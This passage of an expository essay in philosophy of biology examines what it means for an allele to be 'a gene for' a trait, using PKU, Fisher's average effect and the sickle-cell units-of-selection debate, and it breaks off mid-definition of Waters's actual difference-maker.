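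An allele's effect also depends on the genetic background. A male with one copy of apricot has eyes about as dark as those of a female with two copies, and much darker than those of a female with one. Muller traced this to other genes on the X chromosome. Females have two copies of these genes, and the double dose lightens the apricot colour. Eosin is another allele at the same locus, but these genes do not affect its colour, so males and females with the same number of eosin copies have virtually the same eye colour. Comparing eosin with apricot would therefore give different results in the two sexes.

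### What a knockout compares

In a knockout experiment, a researcher disables a gene and compares the resulting organism with an intact one. This tests the difference made by replacing the normal allele with an amorph, an allele with no function. The experiment can show that an organism would lack a trait without the gene, but it may not explain why members of a population differ in that trait, because most of them have a working version of the gene and differ only in which one.

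Orgogozo, Peluffo and Morizot (2016), in *The “Mendelian Gene” and the “Molecular Gene”*, connect these two questions with the classical and molecular concepts of the gene. Their story about the white gene shows how easily the two get mixed up. Alfred Sturtevant and George Beadle wrote a genetics textbook together and realised only after publication that they had been using "gene" differently. Sturtevant took "the white gene" to mean a particular mutant allele, which makes eyes white. Beadle took it to mean all the alleles at the locus, including wild type, so in his sense it is a gene that flies need to have red eyes.

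Muller's curve shows how a knockout can have a large effect when common variants have none. Suppose many wild flies had an allele at the white locus that was half as active as the usual one. A female with two copies would have about as much gene activity as a female with a single wild-type copy, so her eyes would look red. The variant would account for no visible differences among the flies, even though disabling the gene turns the eyes white. Evidence that a trait depends on a gene is therefore not evidence that people or flies differ in the trait because of that gene.

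*Recessive Antimorphic Alleles Overcome Functionally Redundant Loci to Reveal TSO1 Function* compares four mutant alleles of TSO1, a gene in the plant *Arabidopsis*. Two of them disable the gene. Plants with these alleles have normal flowers, and their only defect is that they set few seeds. The other two alleles each change a single amino acid in the protein, and plants with them have severely malformed flowers and growing tips. A botanist who had only the disabling alleles would have concluded that TSO1 is a gene for fertility and has little to do with flowers. The paper's explanation is that other loci can do the work of TSO1 when it is missing, but the altered proteins prevent them from doing so.

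A knockout can also kill the organism before the trait of interest appears. Geneticists know at least 21 alleles of the fruit fly gene Curly, according to Orgogozo and colleagues. All are lethal in two copies, but only two of them bend the wings upwards in a fly with one copy. Disabling both copies of the gene would presumably kill the fly before anyone could observe an effect on its wings.

A gene's activity can differ between two groups even when the alleles that cause the difference belong to another gene. Darwin's finch species with different beaks also differ in how active the gene BMP4 is while the beak develops. Orgogozo and colleagues point out that the mutation responsible could be in another gene that controls BMP4. If so, the species may have the same version of BMP4, and swapping that gene between them would not change their beaks.

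### A disease that depends on diet

Phenylketonuria (PKU) shows how far a change of environment can alter an allele's effect. People with PKU have two damaged alleles of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, an amino acid found in dietary protein. Phenylalanine then accumulates and harms the developing brain. *Can untreated PKU patients escape from intellectual disability?* (van Vliet, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the classical form of the disease, IQ falls to 40 or lower by the age of one. *Showing Value in Newborn Screening* (Grosse, 2015) cites a study in which about 95% of untreated people had below-normal intelligence and about 80% had severe to profound disability.

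In the 1950s, physicians found that a diet low in phenylalanine prevents most of this harm if it begins in early infancy. Robert Guthrie developed a cheap blood test in 1960, and most US states adopted newborn screening between 1963 and 1967. *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* (O'Sullivan, Tomazos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of people treated from infancy. Mean IQ ranged from 94 to 104 in 11 studies of children and from 90 to 107.6 in nine studies of adults, compared with an average of 100 in the general population.

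The diet does not remove the whole difference. In studies with a control group of siblings or other healthy people, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the controls scored 5 to 13 points higher among children and 2 to 16 points higher among adults. *Meta-analyses of cognitive functions in early-treated adults* combined results for 757 adults with PKU and found an average IQ gap of 0.6 standard deviations, or about 9 points. Langeveld, Sirrs and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment goals for adults with early treated PKU*, add that the gaps are larger in older studies, probably because treatment has improved since the late 1960s.

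How well people keep to the diet also matters. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, children on the diet had mean IQs of 97 to 107, compared with 88 to 96 for those who had come off it. The children were not randomly assigned, so families who kept up the diet may have differed in other ways. "Environment" here must also include a person's past, since phenylalanine levels in childhood affect how adults perform decades later.

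An ordinary diet does not guarantee disability either. Van Vliet and colleagues found 59 published cases of people with very high phenylalanine levels who were diagnosed with PKU only after the age of seven but had an IQ of at least 80. Early estimates put such people at 1–2% of those with PKU, and a more recent estimate is closer to 10%. Nobody knows what protected them, but it may be some difference in how phenylalanine enters the brain or in how the brain responds to it. On an ordinary diet, two damaged alleles make severe disability very likely, but other features of the person can still prevent it.

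### What is standard after screening?

Sterelny and Kitcher's definition requires a standard environment, and it is hard to say which environment is standard for PKU. Relatively few people follow a low-phenylalanine diet, so ordinary food is standard if that means common in the whole population. Ordinary food also passes their other test, because it does not reduce the average fitness of the species. If ordinary food is the standard, a damaged allele paired with another damaged allele is still an allele for severe intellectual disability.

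But newborn tests now detect PKU in nearly everyone who has it in developed countries, as ACMG's *Phenylalanine hydroxylase deficiency* reports, and treatment usually follows at once. For people there with two damaged alleles, the usual environment therefore includes a low-phenylalanine diet. So the answer depends on whether one counts the environments of the whole population or only those of people with two damaged alleles.

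The diet itself depends on the alleles. If a baby with PKU had one working allele instead of two damaged ones, the screening test would be normal and the baby would eat ordinary food. Haig defines a gene's environment as what the alternative alleles share, and here they do not share a diet. By his definition, the restricted diet in a country with screening is part of the damaged allele's phenotype, and so is the smaller IQ gap that remains. Someone who knew the allele only from such a country might reasonably call it an allele for a restricted diet.

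Stating what each child eats makes the claim clearer. If both children eat ordinary food, having two damaged alleles rather than one damaged and one working allele usually causes severe disability. If the child with PKU follows the diet and the other child does not, the remaining difference in adult IQ averages about 9 points. Most of the evidence on treated patients concerns this second comparison, because the controls are healthy people with no reason to follow the diet. A third comparison, with both children on the diet, would separate the effect of the alleles from any effect of the food.

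### Lines that cross

Biologists usually draw a genotype's reaction norm as a line on a graph, with the environment along the bottom and the trait up the side. For PKU, one could plot IQ against the amount of phenylalanine in a child's diet. The lines for children with and without the disease would be close together at low intakes and far apart at ordinary ones.

Lines can also have different slopes because some alleles are more sensitive to disturbance. Muller noted that mutant flies vary more in appearance than normal ones, and his curve offers an explanation. Apricot is on the steep part, so a slight change in its activity changes eye colour. The same proportional change in wild-type activity has no visible effect because the curve is nearly flat there.

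The effect of an allele changes sign where the two alleles' lines cross on a graph of the trait against the environment. Suppose that plants with allele G grow to 10 + 2*t* centimetres, where *t* is the temperature in degrees Celsius, and that otherwise identical plants with allele H grow to 30 + *t* centimetres. The lines cross at 20 °C, so plants with G are shorter than plants with H below that temperature and taller above it.

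| Temperature | Height with G | Height with H | Effect of having G rather than H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 30 cm | 40 cm | −10 cm |
| 20 °C | 50 cm | 50 cm | none |
| 30 °C | 70 cm | 60 cm | +10 cm |

G is an allele for shortness in the cold and for tallness in the heat. A botanist who worked only at 20 °C would conclude that the locus has no effect on height. So would one who averaged the results from all three temperatures, even though which allele a plant has affects its height at two of them.

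The average effect across environments also depends on how common each environment is. If 80% of the plants grow at 10 °C and 20% at 30 °C, having G rather than H lowers height by 6 cm on average. If the proportions are reversed, it raises height by 6 cm on average, even though the heights of G and H plants at each temperature have not changed.

### Fisher's average effect

The same thing happens when we average over partner alleles. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher introduced a population-wide measure called the average effect of a gene substitution. It is the change in a trait's mean value when one allele replaces another in a random individual (University of Washington lecture notes on quantitative genetics, 2018).

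Suppose a locus has two alleles, A₁ and A₂, with frequencies *p* and *q*, so *p* + *q* = 1. Geneticists measure the trait from the midpoint between A₁A₁ and A₂A₂ individuals. An A₁A₁ individual has the value +*a*, an A₂A₂ individual has −*a*, and an A₁A₂ individual has *d*. If *d* is 0, the A₁A₂ individual is halfway between the other two. If A₁ is completely dominant, *d* equals *a*.

*Values and Means* derives the average effect by following an allele from parent to offspring. When mating is random, the allele from the other parent is A₁ with probability *p* and A₂ with probability *q*.

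- Offspring that receive A₁ have a mean value of *pa* + *qd*.
- Offspring that receive A₂ have a mean value of *pd* − *qa*.
- The difference is *a*(*p* + *q*) + *d*(*q* − *p*), which simplifies to *a* + *d*(*q* − *p*).

This last expression is the average effect of substituting A₁ for A₂. It depends on allele frequency only because the frequencies determine how often the partner, the other allele in the genotype, is A₁ or A₂. The substitution changes the trait by *a* + *d* if the partner is A₂ (A₂A₂ becomes A₁A₂) and by *a* − *d* if the partner is A₁ (A₁A₂ becomes A₁A₁). A fraction *q* of partners are A₂ and a fraction *p* are A₁, and weighting the two changes by these fractions gives the same formula.

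With complete dominance, and with *a* and *d* both equal to 1, the average effect is 1 + *q* − *p*, or 2*q*. For example, if a red-eyed fly scores +1 and a purple-eyed fly −1, replacing a purple allele with a wild-type one changes the score by 2 when the other allele is purple and by 0 when it is wild type.

| Frequency of the dominant allele, *p* | Partners that are recessive, *q* | Average effect, 2*q* |
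|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The average effect falls by nearly 90% as the dominant allele goes from rare to common, but only the proportions of the genotypes change. In every row, a fly with at least one wild-type allele has red eyes and a fly with two purple alleles has purple eyes.

The sign of the average effect can change too. In overdominance, *d* is greater than *a*, so individuals with one allele of each kind have a higher trait value than individuals with two copies of either allele. For example, where malaria is common, people with one sickle-cell allele survive better than people with two or none. If *a* is 1 and *d* is 2, the average effect of substituting A₁ for A₂ is +2.6 when *p* is 0.1 and −0.6 when *p* is 0.9. The average effect is zero when *p* is 0.75, although each substitution still changes the trait, by +3 if the individual's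 other allele is A₂ and by −1 if it is A₁.

Animal breeders meet this problem when they cross two lines. *Predicting the purebred-crossbred genetic correlation from the genetic variance components* gives an allele in one line separate average effects for purebred and crossbred offspring, because the partner alleles come from different populations. Suppose the dominant allele has a frequency of 0.9 in the first line and 0.1 in the second, with *a* and *d* again equal to 1. Substituting it for the alternative allele in a gamete (an egg or sperm) from the first line has an average effect of 0.2 if the mate is from the same line and 1.8 if the mate is from the other. A breeder who chose parents by their purebred offspring's performance could badly underestimate the allele's effect in a cross.

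### Why average at all?

An average effect hides a lot, but *Uncovering the Genetic Architectures of Quantitative Traits* explains why reporting the effect of a substitution separately for each genetic background is impossible in practice. The human genome has roughly 10 million sites at which a single DNA letter varies and both versions have a frequency above 1%. Each site allows three genotypes, so there are 3 to the power of 10 million possible combinations. Almost none of them will ever exist, let alone in enough people to measure the substitution's effect.

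Fisher described an allele's average effect in words as the result of an imagined replacement of alleles, but he defined it mathematically as roughly the slope of the line that best predicts the trait from the number of copies of the allele. *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* recounts how the geneticist Douglas Falconer noticed that the two do not generally agree when mating is not random.

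In an extreme case, a population is so inbred that every individual has two identical alleles, and *a* and *d* both equal 1. Replacing one A₂ with A₁ turns A₂A₂ into A₁A₂ and raises the trait by 2, while replacing one A₁ with A₂ turns A₁A₁ into A₁A₂ and changes nothing. A₁A₁ individuals exceed A₂A₂ individuals by 2 and have two more copies of A₁, so the regression slope is 1 per copy, which matches neither effect.

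Fisher also used the average excess, which compares individuals by the allele they carry instead of imagining one allele replaced by another. In the inbred population it is 2, because individuals who carry one A₁ carry a second. The average excess therefore combines the effect of an allele with the effects of the alleles it usually occurs with. Falconer, in *A note on Fisher's average effect and average excess*, showed that it reduces to the simple formula *a* + *d*(*q* − *p*) when mating is random. Replacements in either direction and the regression then give the same value.

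Natural selection also changes average effects over time, because it changes allele frequencies. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* explains that Fisher's best-known theorem about selection keeps the average effects fixed at their starting values while the frequencies change. For a dominant allele that selection favours, this approximation is good over one generation but poor over a hundred. Once the allele has replaced all the others, it accounts for none of the actual differences in the population, which are the differences that matter in Waters's later account of causes.

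### Relative, but not subjective

Whether an allele is "a gene for" a trait depends on the alternative allele, the environment and the population, but it is not a matter of opinion. A town can be north of one city and south of another, and both are facts. Similarly, the apricot allele lowers a fly's pigment relative to wild type and raises it relative to white.

Researchers choose the comparison to suit their purposes. A physician treating PKU wants to know what happens on the diet, while a historian of medicine may want to know what happened before the diet existed. But once researchers have specified the alleles, the partner, the environment and the outcome, they can be wrong about the answer. Muller could define antimorphs as he liked, but whether an allele passed the test depended on its effects, and he came to think that his own evidence had been inadequate.

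Grosse makes a similar point about the value of newborn screening. Whether a programme is cost-effective depends on what it is compared with, and many early evaluations used the wrong comparison. They compared screened children to people with PKU who had never had the diet. Measuring the effect of screening itself requires comparing screened children to children diagnosed later but then treated in the same way. Some children diagnosed later would get the diet in time to benefit, so the early evaluations may have counted part of the diet's benefit as a benefit of screening.

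Stating the alternative allele, the environment and the population also shows whether people disagree about the facts. If one person says that the alleles behind PKU cause severe disability and another says that they don't, they may be thinking of different diets. If both mean treated adults, but one puts the remaining IQ gap at 2 points and the other at 16, they disagree about a fact, and better-matched control groups could show which estimate is closer.

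## Can an allele be selected for an effect that depends on its company?

The meaning of "a gene for" a trait matters in evolutionary biology because biologists have long disputed what natural selection acts on. In the 1960s, they often explained traits by their benefit to a group or a species without checking whether a simpler explanation would do. George Williams argued in 1966 that they should prefer the lowest level at which selection could explain a trait, and Dawkins popularized this view a decade later. Both took that level to be the gene, because copies of an allele can last for many generations, while organisms die and groups break up.

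Sterelny and Kitcher defended the view that selection acts on genes. As the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd recounts in *Why the Gene Will Not Return* (2005), they required anything that selection favours to have a systematic effect on its own representation in future generations. But an allele's effect can depend on the allele it is paired with, and some alleles help an organism in one pairing and kill it in another. In *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that selection does not act on such alleles at all.

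### Sickle-cell anaemia

Their main example was sickle-cell anaemia, a case of overdominance in which the trait is fitness. The locus affects haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People with two copies of the sickle-cell allele, S, have the disease, while people with one S and one copy of the usual allele, A, are mostly healthy and resist malaria. Geneticists also call this heterozygote advantage, because an individual with two different alleles at a locus is a heterozygote.

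Suppose that malaria is common and that, in groups of equal size, people with AS have 100 children for every 85 born to people with AA, while people with SS have none. The relative fitnesses are then 1 for AS, 0.85 for AA and 0 for SS. These values are illustrative, and modern treatment allows many people with sickle-cell anaemia to have children.

Let *q* be the frequency of S. If people mate at random, the partner of any given allele is S with probability *q* and A with probability 1 − *q*. The average fitness of each allele is therefore:

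- for A, 0.85(1 − *q*) + 1*q*, which simplifies to 0.85 + 0.15*q*
- for S, 1(1 − *q*) + 0*q*, which simplifies to 1 − *q*

S has the higher average when 1 − *q* is greater than 0.85 + 0.15*q*, which is when *q* is less than 0.15/1.15, or about 13%.

| Frequency of S | Average fitness of A | Average fitness of S | Advantage of S over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.85 | 0.99 | +0.14 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.95 | +0.09 |
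| 13% | 0.87 | 0.87 | none |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

S becomes more common when its frequency is below 13% and less common when it is above, so the population settles at 13%. The last column is Fisher's average effect with fitness as the trait. It changes sign because S is paired with another S more often as it becomes more common.

Sober and Lewontin accepted calculations like this one but held that the averages misrepresent the causes. On their account, the pair of alleles protects people or makes them ill. The three genotypes have the same fitnesses in every row, and biologists calculate the average for each allele from those fitnesses. The philosopher William Wimsatt had already worried in 1980 that describing selection in terms of genes might be mere "genetic bookkeeping".

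The equilibrium at 13% shows why they were dissatisfied. Suppose the fitnesses are chances of surviving to adulthood, and there are 10,000 newborns. About 7,561 have AA, 2,268 have AS and 170 have SS. Of these, 1,134 with AA and all 170 with SS die. Survival depends on genotype, yet A and S each lose 13% of their copies, so neither has an advantage. Since selection requires a difference in fitness, someone who looked only at the alleles' average fitnesses would conclude that no selection was taking place.

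The averages also contain less information than the genotype fitnesses. If all three genotypes had a fitness of 0.87, A and S would each average 0.87, just as they do at the sickle-cell equilibrium, but a person's chance of survival would not depend on this locus. *Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?* (2014) makes the general point that biologists can calculate the allele averages from the genotype fitnesses and the allele frequencies but cannot work backwards. Even with a complete curve of allele fitness against frequency, they may be unable to tell whether it results from heterozygote advantage or from genotypes whose own fitnesses change as they become more common.

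### Must a benefit be uniform?

Sober and Lewontin's conclusion also depends on a premise about causes. A property can become more common without causing its own success, for instance because it usually occurs with another, useful property. Sober therefore used the phrase "selection for" a property only when the property causes the success. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), he required that the property raise fitness in at least one relevant background and lower it in none.

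The premise has some appeal. Suppose a drug cures patients with one blood type and kills patients with another. If the first type is more common, the drug saves more people than it kills, but it would be odd to say simply that the drug promotes survival, since a doctor would want to know a patient's blood type before prescribing it.

S fails Sober's test. Replacing A with S raises fitness from 0.85 to 1 if the partner is A, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if the partner is S. A fails too, since replacing S with A has the opposite effects. The genotype AS passes because it has the highest fitness whatever the allele frequencies are. Sober and Lewontin concluded that there is selection for the genotype but not for either allele.

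Sterelny and Kitcher replied that the two alleles are part of each other's environments. They divided the copies of both alleles into those beside an S and those beside an A. Beside an S, having A rather than S raises fitness from 0 to 1, and beside an A, having S rather than A raises it from 0.85 to 1. Each allele has a uniform effect within each group, as Sober required.

This also answers the puzzle about equilibrium for them. When S is at 13%, 87% of partners are A, and S has an advantage of 0.15 beside them. The other 13% are S, and beside them it has a disadvantage of 1. Weighted by how often they occur, the advantage and the disadvantage both come to 0.13. On this description, selection still acts on the alleles at equilibrium, but it favours S beside A and A beside S, and the two effects cancel out. The division loses no information, because it keeps the three numbers 0.85, 1 and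 0 separate. Sober and Lewontin's complaint about averages is correct, but it does not apply to an account that specifies the partner.

Sterelny and Kitcher also argued that the uniformity premise rules out too much. Their counterexample was a population of moths in a wood where soot has blackened some trees and left others with clean, pale bark. On the black trees, birds find pale moths more easily than dark ones. A dark moth is easier to see on pale bark, so dark colour lowers its fitness there. By Sober's test there is then no selection for dark colour in this wood, a conclusion few biologists would accept if nine trees in ten were black and dark moths became more common every year.

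Someone who wants to keep the premise can say that selection favours dark colour on the black trees and opposes it on the pale ones. That is reasonable, but Sterelny and Kitcher did the same with partner alleles. The genotype AS needs similar treatment, since it has an advantage over AA only where malaria is present. Sober and Lewontin therefore have to restrict the relevant backgrounds to malarial regions before AS can pass the test.

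Sober and Lewontin could answer that a partner allele is unlike a tree or a mosquito because the two alleles share a body and survive or die together. This is a good reason to study bodies, but it does not follow from the uniformity premise, which concerns only whether an effect is the same in every relevant background. To reach their conclusion, they need a separate argument that a partner cannot count as part of an allele's environment.

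### Visible bodies and hidden genes

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1980) gave a different reason for treating bodies as the units of selection. He argued against Dawkins that selection cannot act on genes directly and must work through the organisms that contain them. A bird hunting moths responds to the colour of their wings, not to their DNA.

The philosopher Robert Brandon (1982) made this objection precise with a notion from probability theory called screening off. Let *n* be the number of offspring an organism has, P its phenotype and G its genotype. Brandon's claim was that phenotype screens off genotype from reproductive success:

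- Pr(*n* | P and G) = Pr(*n* | P)
- Pr(*n* | P and G) ≠ Pr(*n* | G)

The equality means that once we know an organism's phenotype, learning its genotype does not help us predict how many offspring it will have. The inequality means that when we know only the genotype, learning the phenotype does help.

For example, suppose that the allele for dark wings is dominant. If a moth with two copies of it and a moth with one copy are equally dark and otherwise alike, birds are equally likely to eat them, despite their different genotypes. But if someone paints one of two genetically identical dark moths pale, their chances of survival will differ. Brandon argued that changing an organism's genotype can affect its reproductive success only if its phenotype changes too, whereas changing its phenotype can have an effect even if its genotype stays the same.

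Sterelny and Kitcher replied that tampering with the phenotype changes the allele's environment. Having the dark allele rather than the pale one affects survival when moths are unpainted, but not when someone has painted them all pale. An allele that loses its effect when conditions change can still have had that effect before, just as the alleles behind PKU still cause disability in people who eat ordinary food.

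We should also expect Brandon's probabilities if the allele is a cause. The allele affects wing colour, which affects the moth's chance of being eaten. In a chain like this, the nearer cause generally screens off the more distant one. Colour can itself be largely screened off, because once we know whether a bird ate the moth before it could breed, knowing its colour adds little to our estimate of how many offspring it had. If screening off showed that genotypes are not causes of reproductive success, it would also show that colours are not.

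Screening off is more useful for finding where organisms and their surroundings meet. The philosopher David Hull used "interactor" for anything that interacts as a whole with its environment so that some genes get copied more than others, and "replicator" for anything that passes on its structure when copied. Moths are interactors, and their alleles are replicators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) treats as separate questions which things are interactors, which are replicators, which benefit from selection in the long run, and which have adaptations.

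Gould and Dawkins were therefore partly answering different questions. Dawkins agreed that selection works on genes through bodies, which he called "vehicles", but he thought "unit of selection" should refer to replicators. Gould's remark about visibility is usually correct as a claim about interactors, and Dawkins did not need to deny it.

Alleles are sometimes interactors as well. House mice have an allele called t that distorts inheritance. In a male with one copy of t and one ordinary allele, well over 80% of the sperm carry t, instead of the usual half. This advantage arises inside a single body, at the expense of the ordinary allele. Counting the male's pups would not reveal it, because he can have an ordinary number and still pass t to most of them. Lloyd agrees that genes are the interactors in cases like this.

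### Does the gene-level account borrow its causes?

Sterelny and Kitcher went further than Dawkins. They held that every process of selection can be adequately described in terms of the causal powers of genes, and that nothing in nature is uniquely "the target" of selection. In 1990 they and Waters wrote that philosophers and biologists could stop arguing about the real unit of selection once they recognised that several descriptions were equally good. Lloyd attacks this position in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*.

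Lloyd points out that the formula for the average fitness of A contains the fitnesses of AA and AS. In the example above, these are 0.85 and 1, and a biologist has to study people with each genotype to find them. Sterelny and Kitcher rename "the fitness of AS" as "the fitness of S beside A". Lloyd argues that the new name adds no new cause, so the gene-level account takes both its numbers and its causal content from the organism level.

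The objection has more force when selection also works on groups. Males with two copies of t are sterile. Lewontin and the geneticist Leslie Dunn found that t was less common in house mice than one would expect from its advantage in sperm and the sterility of these males. House mice live in small breeding groups, and sometimes every male in a group has two copies of t. The females then have no fertile mates, and the group dies out along with all its copies of t. When Lewontin and Dunn took these extinctions into account, they found a substantial effect.

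Waters showed how to describe this case from an allele's point of view: divide its environments by the allele it is paired with, the sex of the mouse carrying it and the kind of group that mouse belongs to, then average its success over all of them. Lloyd asks how Waters knows to include the kind of group. Lewontin and Dunn discovered that it matters by looking for selection between groups. Sterelny, Kitcher and Waters would need the same methods to decide how to divide the environment, although they had dismissed the debate that produced those methods.

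This seems right as an objection to abandoning the debate. A biologist who doesn't ask whether groups matter may overlook something that affects the allele's frequency, and calling the group part of the environment does not identify it. But it does not follow that alleles have no effects of their own.

In a 2005 reply, Waters denied that facts about organisms belong exclusively to the organism-level model. He argued that any account of how an allele succeeds must include information about its environment, so using that information does not make the account derivative. In *Pluralism without Genic Causes?* (2005), Lloyd, Dunn and colleagues answered that the gene-level models are derivative both mathematically and historically. The researchers who first worked out the inheritance of sickle-cell anaemia used genotypes, and others later translated their results into allele terms. Lloyd and colleagues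 know of no case in which biologists working only at the gene level discovered an effect of groups that others had missed.

That record is a good reason to keep studying organisms and groups, and Waters accepted that practical considerations favour models with several levels. But the record is not evidence about what would happen if one allele replaced another. The fitness of AS, for example, does not depend on who first measured it.

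Waters also appealed to the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Suppose a child in a malarial region would otherwise have AA. If we could replace one A with S at conception, the child's relative fitness would rise from 0.85 to 1. By Woodward's standard, the allele is a cause, and so is the genotype, since replacing the allele changes the genotype. Lloyd and colleagues respond that they never claimed that the genotype was the only true cause, but deny that there is an *independent* gene-level model of the causes. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appeared, because we have to specify an allele's partner when we claim that the allele makes a difference, so the claim need not be independent of the partner.

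A further answer to Lloyd is that the dependence runs both ways. Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman (2008), in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation*, explain that biologists cannot predict the next generation's genotypes without knowing how parents pass on single alleles. In most cases a heterozygote passes each allele to half its offspring, but a male mouse with one t does not, and this is a fact about alleles in sperm. If a model loses its claim to describe causes whenever it takes information from another level, models of genotypes lose it too. Lloyd's own conclusion is that an adequate account needs several levels. Her arguments support that much better than they support the title of *Pluralism without Genic Causes?*

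### Where the two sides could be wrong

Lloyd credits Lewontin with a general argument against one of the factual claims in this dispute, that allele frequencies are enough to predict evolution. To average an allele's fitness over its partners, a biologist must know how often the allele occurs with each partner. The biologist can work this out from allele frequencies only if individuals mate at random.

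Self-fertilising plants are a counterexample. Half the offspring of a self-fertilising heterozygote are heterozygotes, and the rest have two copies of one allele or the other. If every plant in the first generation is a heterozygote and there is no selection, the proportion of heterozygotes falls from 100% to 50%, 25% and then 12.5% over the next three generations, while the frequency of each allele stays at 50%.

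With selection, even the allele frequencies can change differently in populations that start with the same ones. Imagine two plant populations in which 13% of the alleles are S and the genotypes have the same fitnesses as in the sickle-cell example. In the first, the plants mate at random, and S stays at 13%. In the second, the plants have fertilised themselves for so many generations that there are no heterozygotes, so every copy of S is in an SS plant. SS plants leave no offspring, so S disappears in one generation. The starting frequency of S is therefore not enough to predict its frequency in the next generation.

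Sterelny and Kitcher can deal with this example by recording how often S occurs beside S and how often it occurs beside A. But this is the same information as the genotype frequencies. A gene-level account makes correct predictions only if it includes this information.

Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman discuss species in which the number of offspring depends on the combination of mates, so that fertility is a property of the pair. A genotype may then do well with one kind of mate and badly with another. If the uniformity premise disqualifies S because its effect depends on its partner allele, it would also disqualify such a genotype because its success depends on its mate.

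Brandon and Nijhout (2006), in *The Empirical Nonequivalence of Genic and Genotypic Models of Selection*, claimed to have found another factual disagreement. It concerns genetic drift, the random change in allele frequencies that occurs in any finite population. As a rule of thumb, they took selection to dominate if 4*Ns* is at least 10 and drift if it is at most 0.1, where *N* is the effective population size and *s* is the difference in fitness between the genotypes. They then applied the same thresholds to the difference in average fitness between the alleles. This difference is zero at an equilibrium like the sickle-cell one, so by this rule drift should dominate however large the population is. In fact, selection keeps a large population close to the equilibrium, as the genotype model predicts, and they concluded that the gene-level model was false.

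*Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?* finds a mistake in this argument. The thresholds classify predictions, and numbers chosen for differences between genotypes cannot be reused for differences between alleles. Similarly, someone who defines "much faster" as at least 1 kilometre per hour faster cannot switch to miles and keep the number 1.

The difference in average fitness between the alleles is also zero only at equilibrium. If chance raises S from 13% to 20% in the sickle-cell example, the average fitness of A becomes 0.88 and that of S becomes 0.80. S then falls to about 18.5% in the next generation, whether calculated from the alleles or from the genotypes. If chance lowers S to 5%, S has the advantage and becomes more common again. In both models, selection pulls the population back towards equilibrium, provided that the biologist recalculates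 the allele averages as the frequencies change.

Evidence could also show either side to be wrong about whether the extinction of groups keeps t rare in mice, or about whether S protects people from malaria when paired with A. But suppose one biologist says that selection favours the genotype AS, and another says that it favours S beside A and A beside S. If both use the fitnesses 0.85, 1 and 0 and the same rules of mating and inheritance, they will make the same predictions about every population. They disagree about whether to say "selected for" when a benefit depends on the partner allele, and measuring survival could not resolve that disagreement.

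Critics of the gene-level view no longer rely on sickle-cell anaemia as Sober and Lewontin did. In 1994 Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson treated both descriptions of heterozygote advantage as accounts of selection among individual organisms. The philosopher Samir Okasha argued in 2006 that gene-level accounts misrepresent the causes in some kinds of selection, but he did not think heterozygote advantage was a clear example.

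## Does making the difference set genes apart from other causes?

Any factor with two possible states can be said to make a difference, and most such factors are not genes. Temperature, diet and the contents of an egg cell all make differences to traits. If an allele is "for" a trait because the allele makes a difference to that trait, then by the same definition some environments are "for" traits too.

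Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray raised this kind of objection to gene-centred biology. They belong to a loose school called developmental systems theory, whose members hold that organisms inherit much more than DNA and that genes are "on a par" with the other causes of development. *Varieties of Parity* (Stegmann 2012) separates seven things this could mean. Nobody disputes the mildest, that development needs both genes and other factors. Another is that all these factors contribute in the same way, which hardly anyone believes and Griffiths has dismissed as a parody.

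An effect depends on many things, and the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill saw no scientific basis for calling one of them the cause and the rest mere conditions. If Mill was right, geneticists who single out a gene do so because they are interested in genes, not because they have found a special kind of cause.

### Environments for traits

In many turtles, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. Griffiths and Gray, in *The Developmental Systems Perspective*, describe aphids that depend on bacteria living inside them. Mothers pass the bacteria to their eggs or embryos, and aphids that lose them to antibiotics are stunted and sterile and die early. The general form of the claim fits this case unchanged. In aphids of a given genotype, having the bacteria rather than lacking them causes normal rather than stunted growth. By Dawkins's convention,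 these are bacteria for normal growth. Likewise, among children with two damaged PKU alleles, a low-phenylalanine diet is a diet for normal intelligence.

Griffiths and Gray add that biologists can swap the roles of gene and environment. They can trace differences in a trait to genes by raising different genotypes in identical conditions, or to the environment by raising clones in different conditions. Haig's definition of the environment as whatever the alternatives share also allows this swap, because alleles become part of the environment when the alternatives are two diets.

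Anyone who reads "a gene for" as a difference-making claim therefore has to accept the symmetry between genes and environmental causes. That is a problem only for people who wanted the phrase to mean that genes control the trait and the environment merely supports it. Dawkins's "gene for reading" already depended on schools, and he could have agreed that there are schools for reading in the same sense. But the symmetry doesn't explain why biologists often speak of genes for traits and seldom of diets or temperatures for them.

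One answer, from Dawkins, is that genes replicate themselves, errors included, and other factors do not. The aphids' bacteria are an awkward case for him, because a lineage that loses them produces offspring without them, even though its genes have not changed. In any case, his reply concerns which differences are inherited, and a factor can still make a difference that lasts only one generation.

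The symmetry also does not make all causes equally good answers to a particular question. When a cell copies DNA, an enzyme called DNA polymerase joins the building blocks, or bases, into a new strand. Stegmann asks why the cell adds the base adenine at a given point rather than a different base. It adds adenine because the old strand has thymine there, and adenine pairs with thymine. The enzyme is just as necessary, but it joins whichever base fits, so it explains why there is a new strand but not why the strand has adenine there.

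However, the contrast alone does not single out the old strand, because a different pairing rule would also have put a different base there. Stegmann suggests that biologists pass over the rule because it stays the same from one base to the next, while the old strand varies.

### What actually varies

Waters had already made variation the centre of an answer to Mill. In *Causes that Make a Difference* (2007), he aimed to show that genes and the other factors in a cell are not on a par, and that the reason is more than bias or interest. His central idea is the actual difference-maker. Ward (2023), in *Explaining Individual Differences*, sets out the definition. A factor X is an actual difference-maker for a trait Y in a population when:

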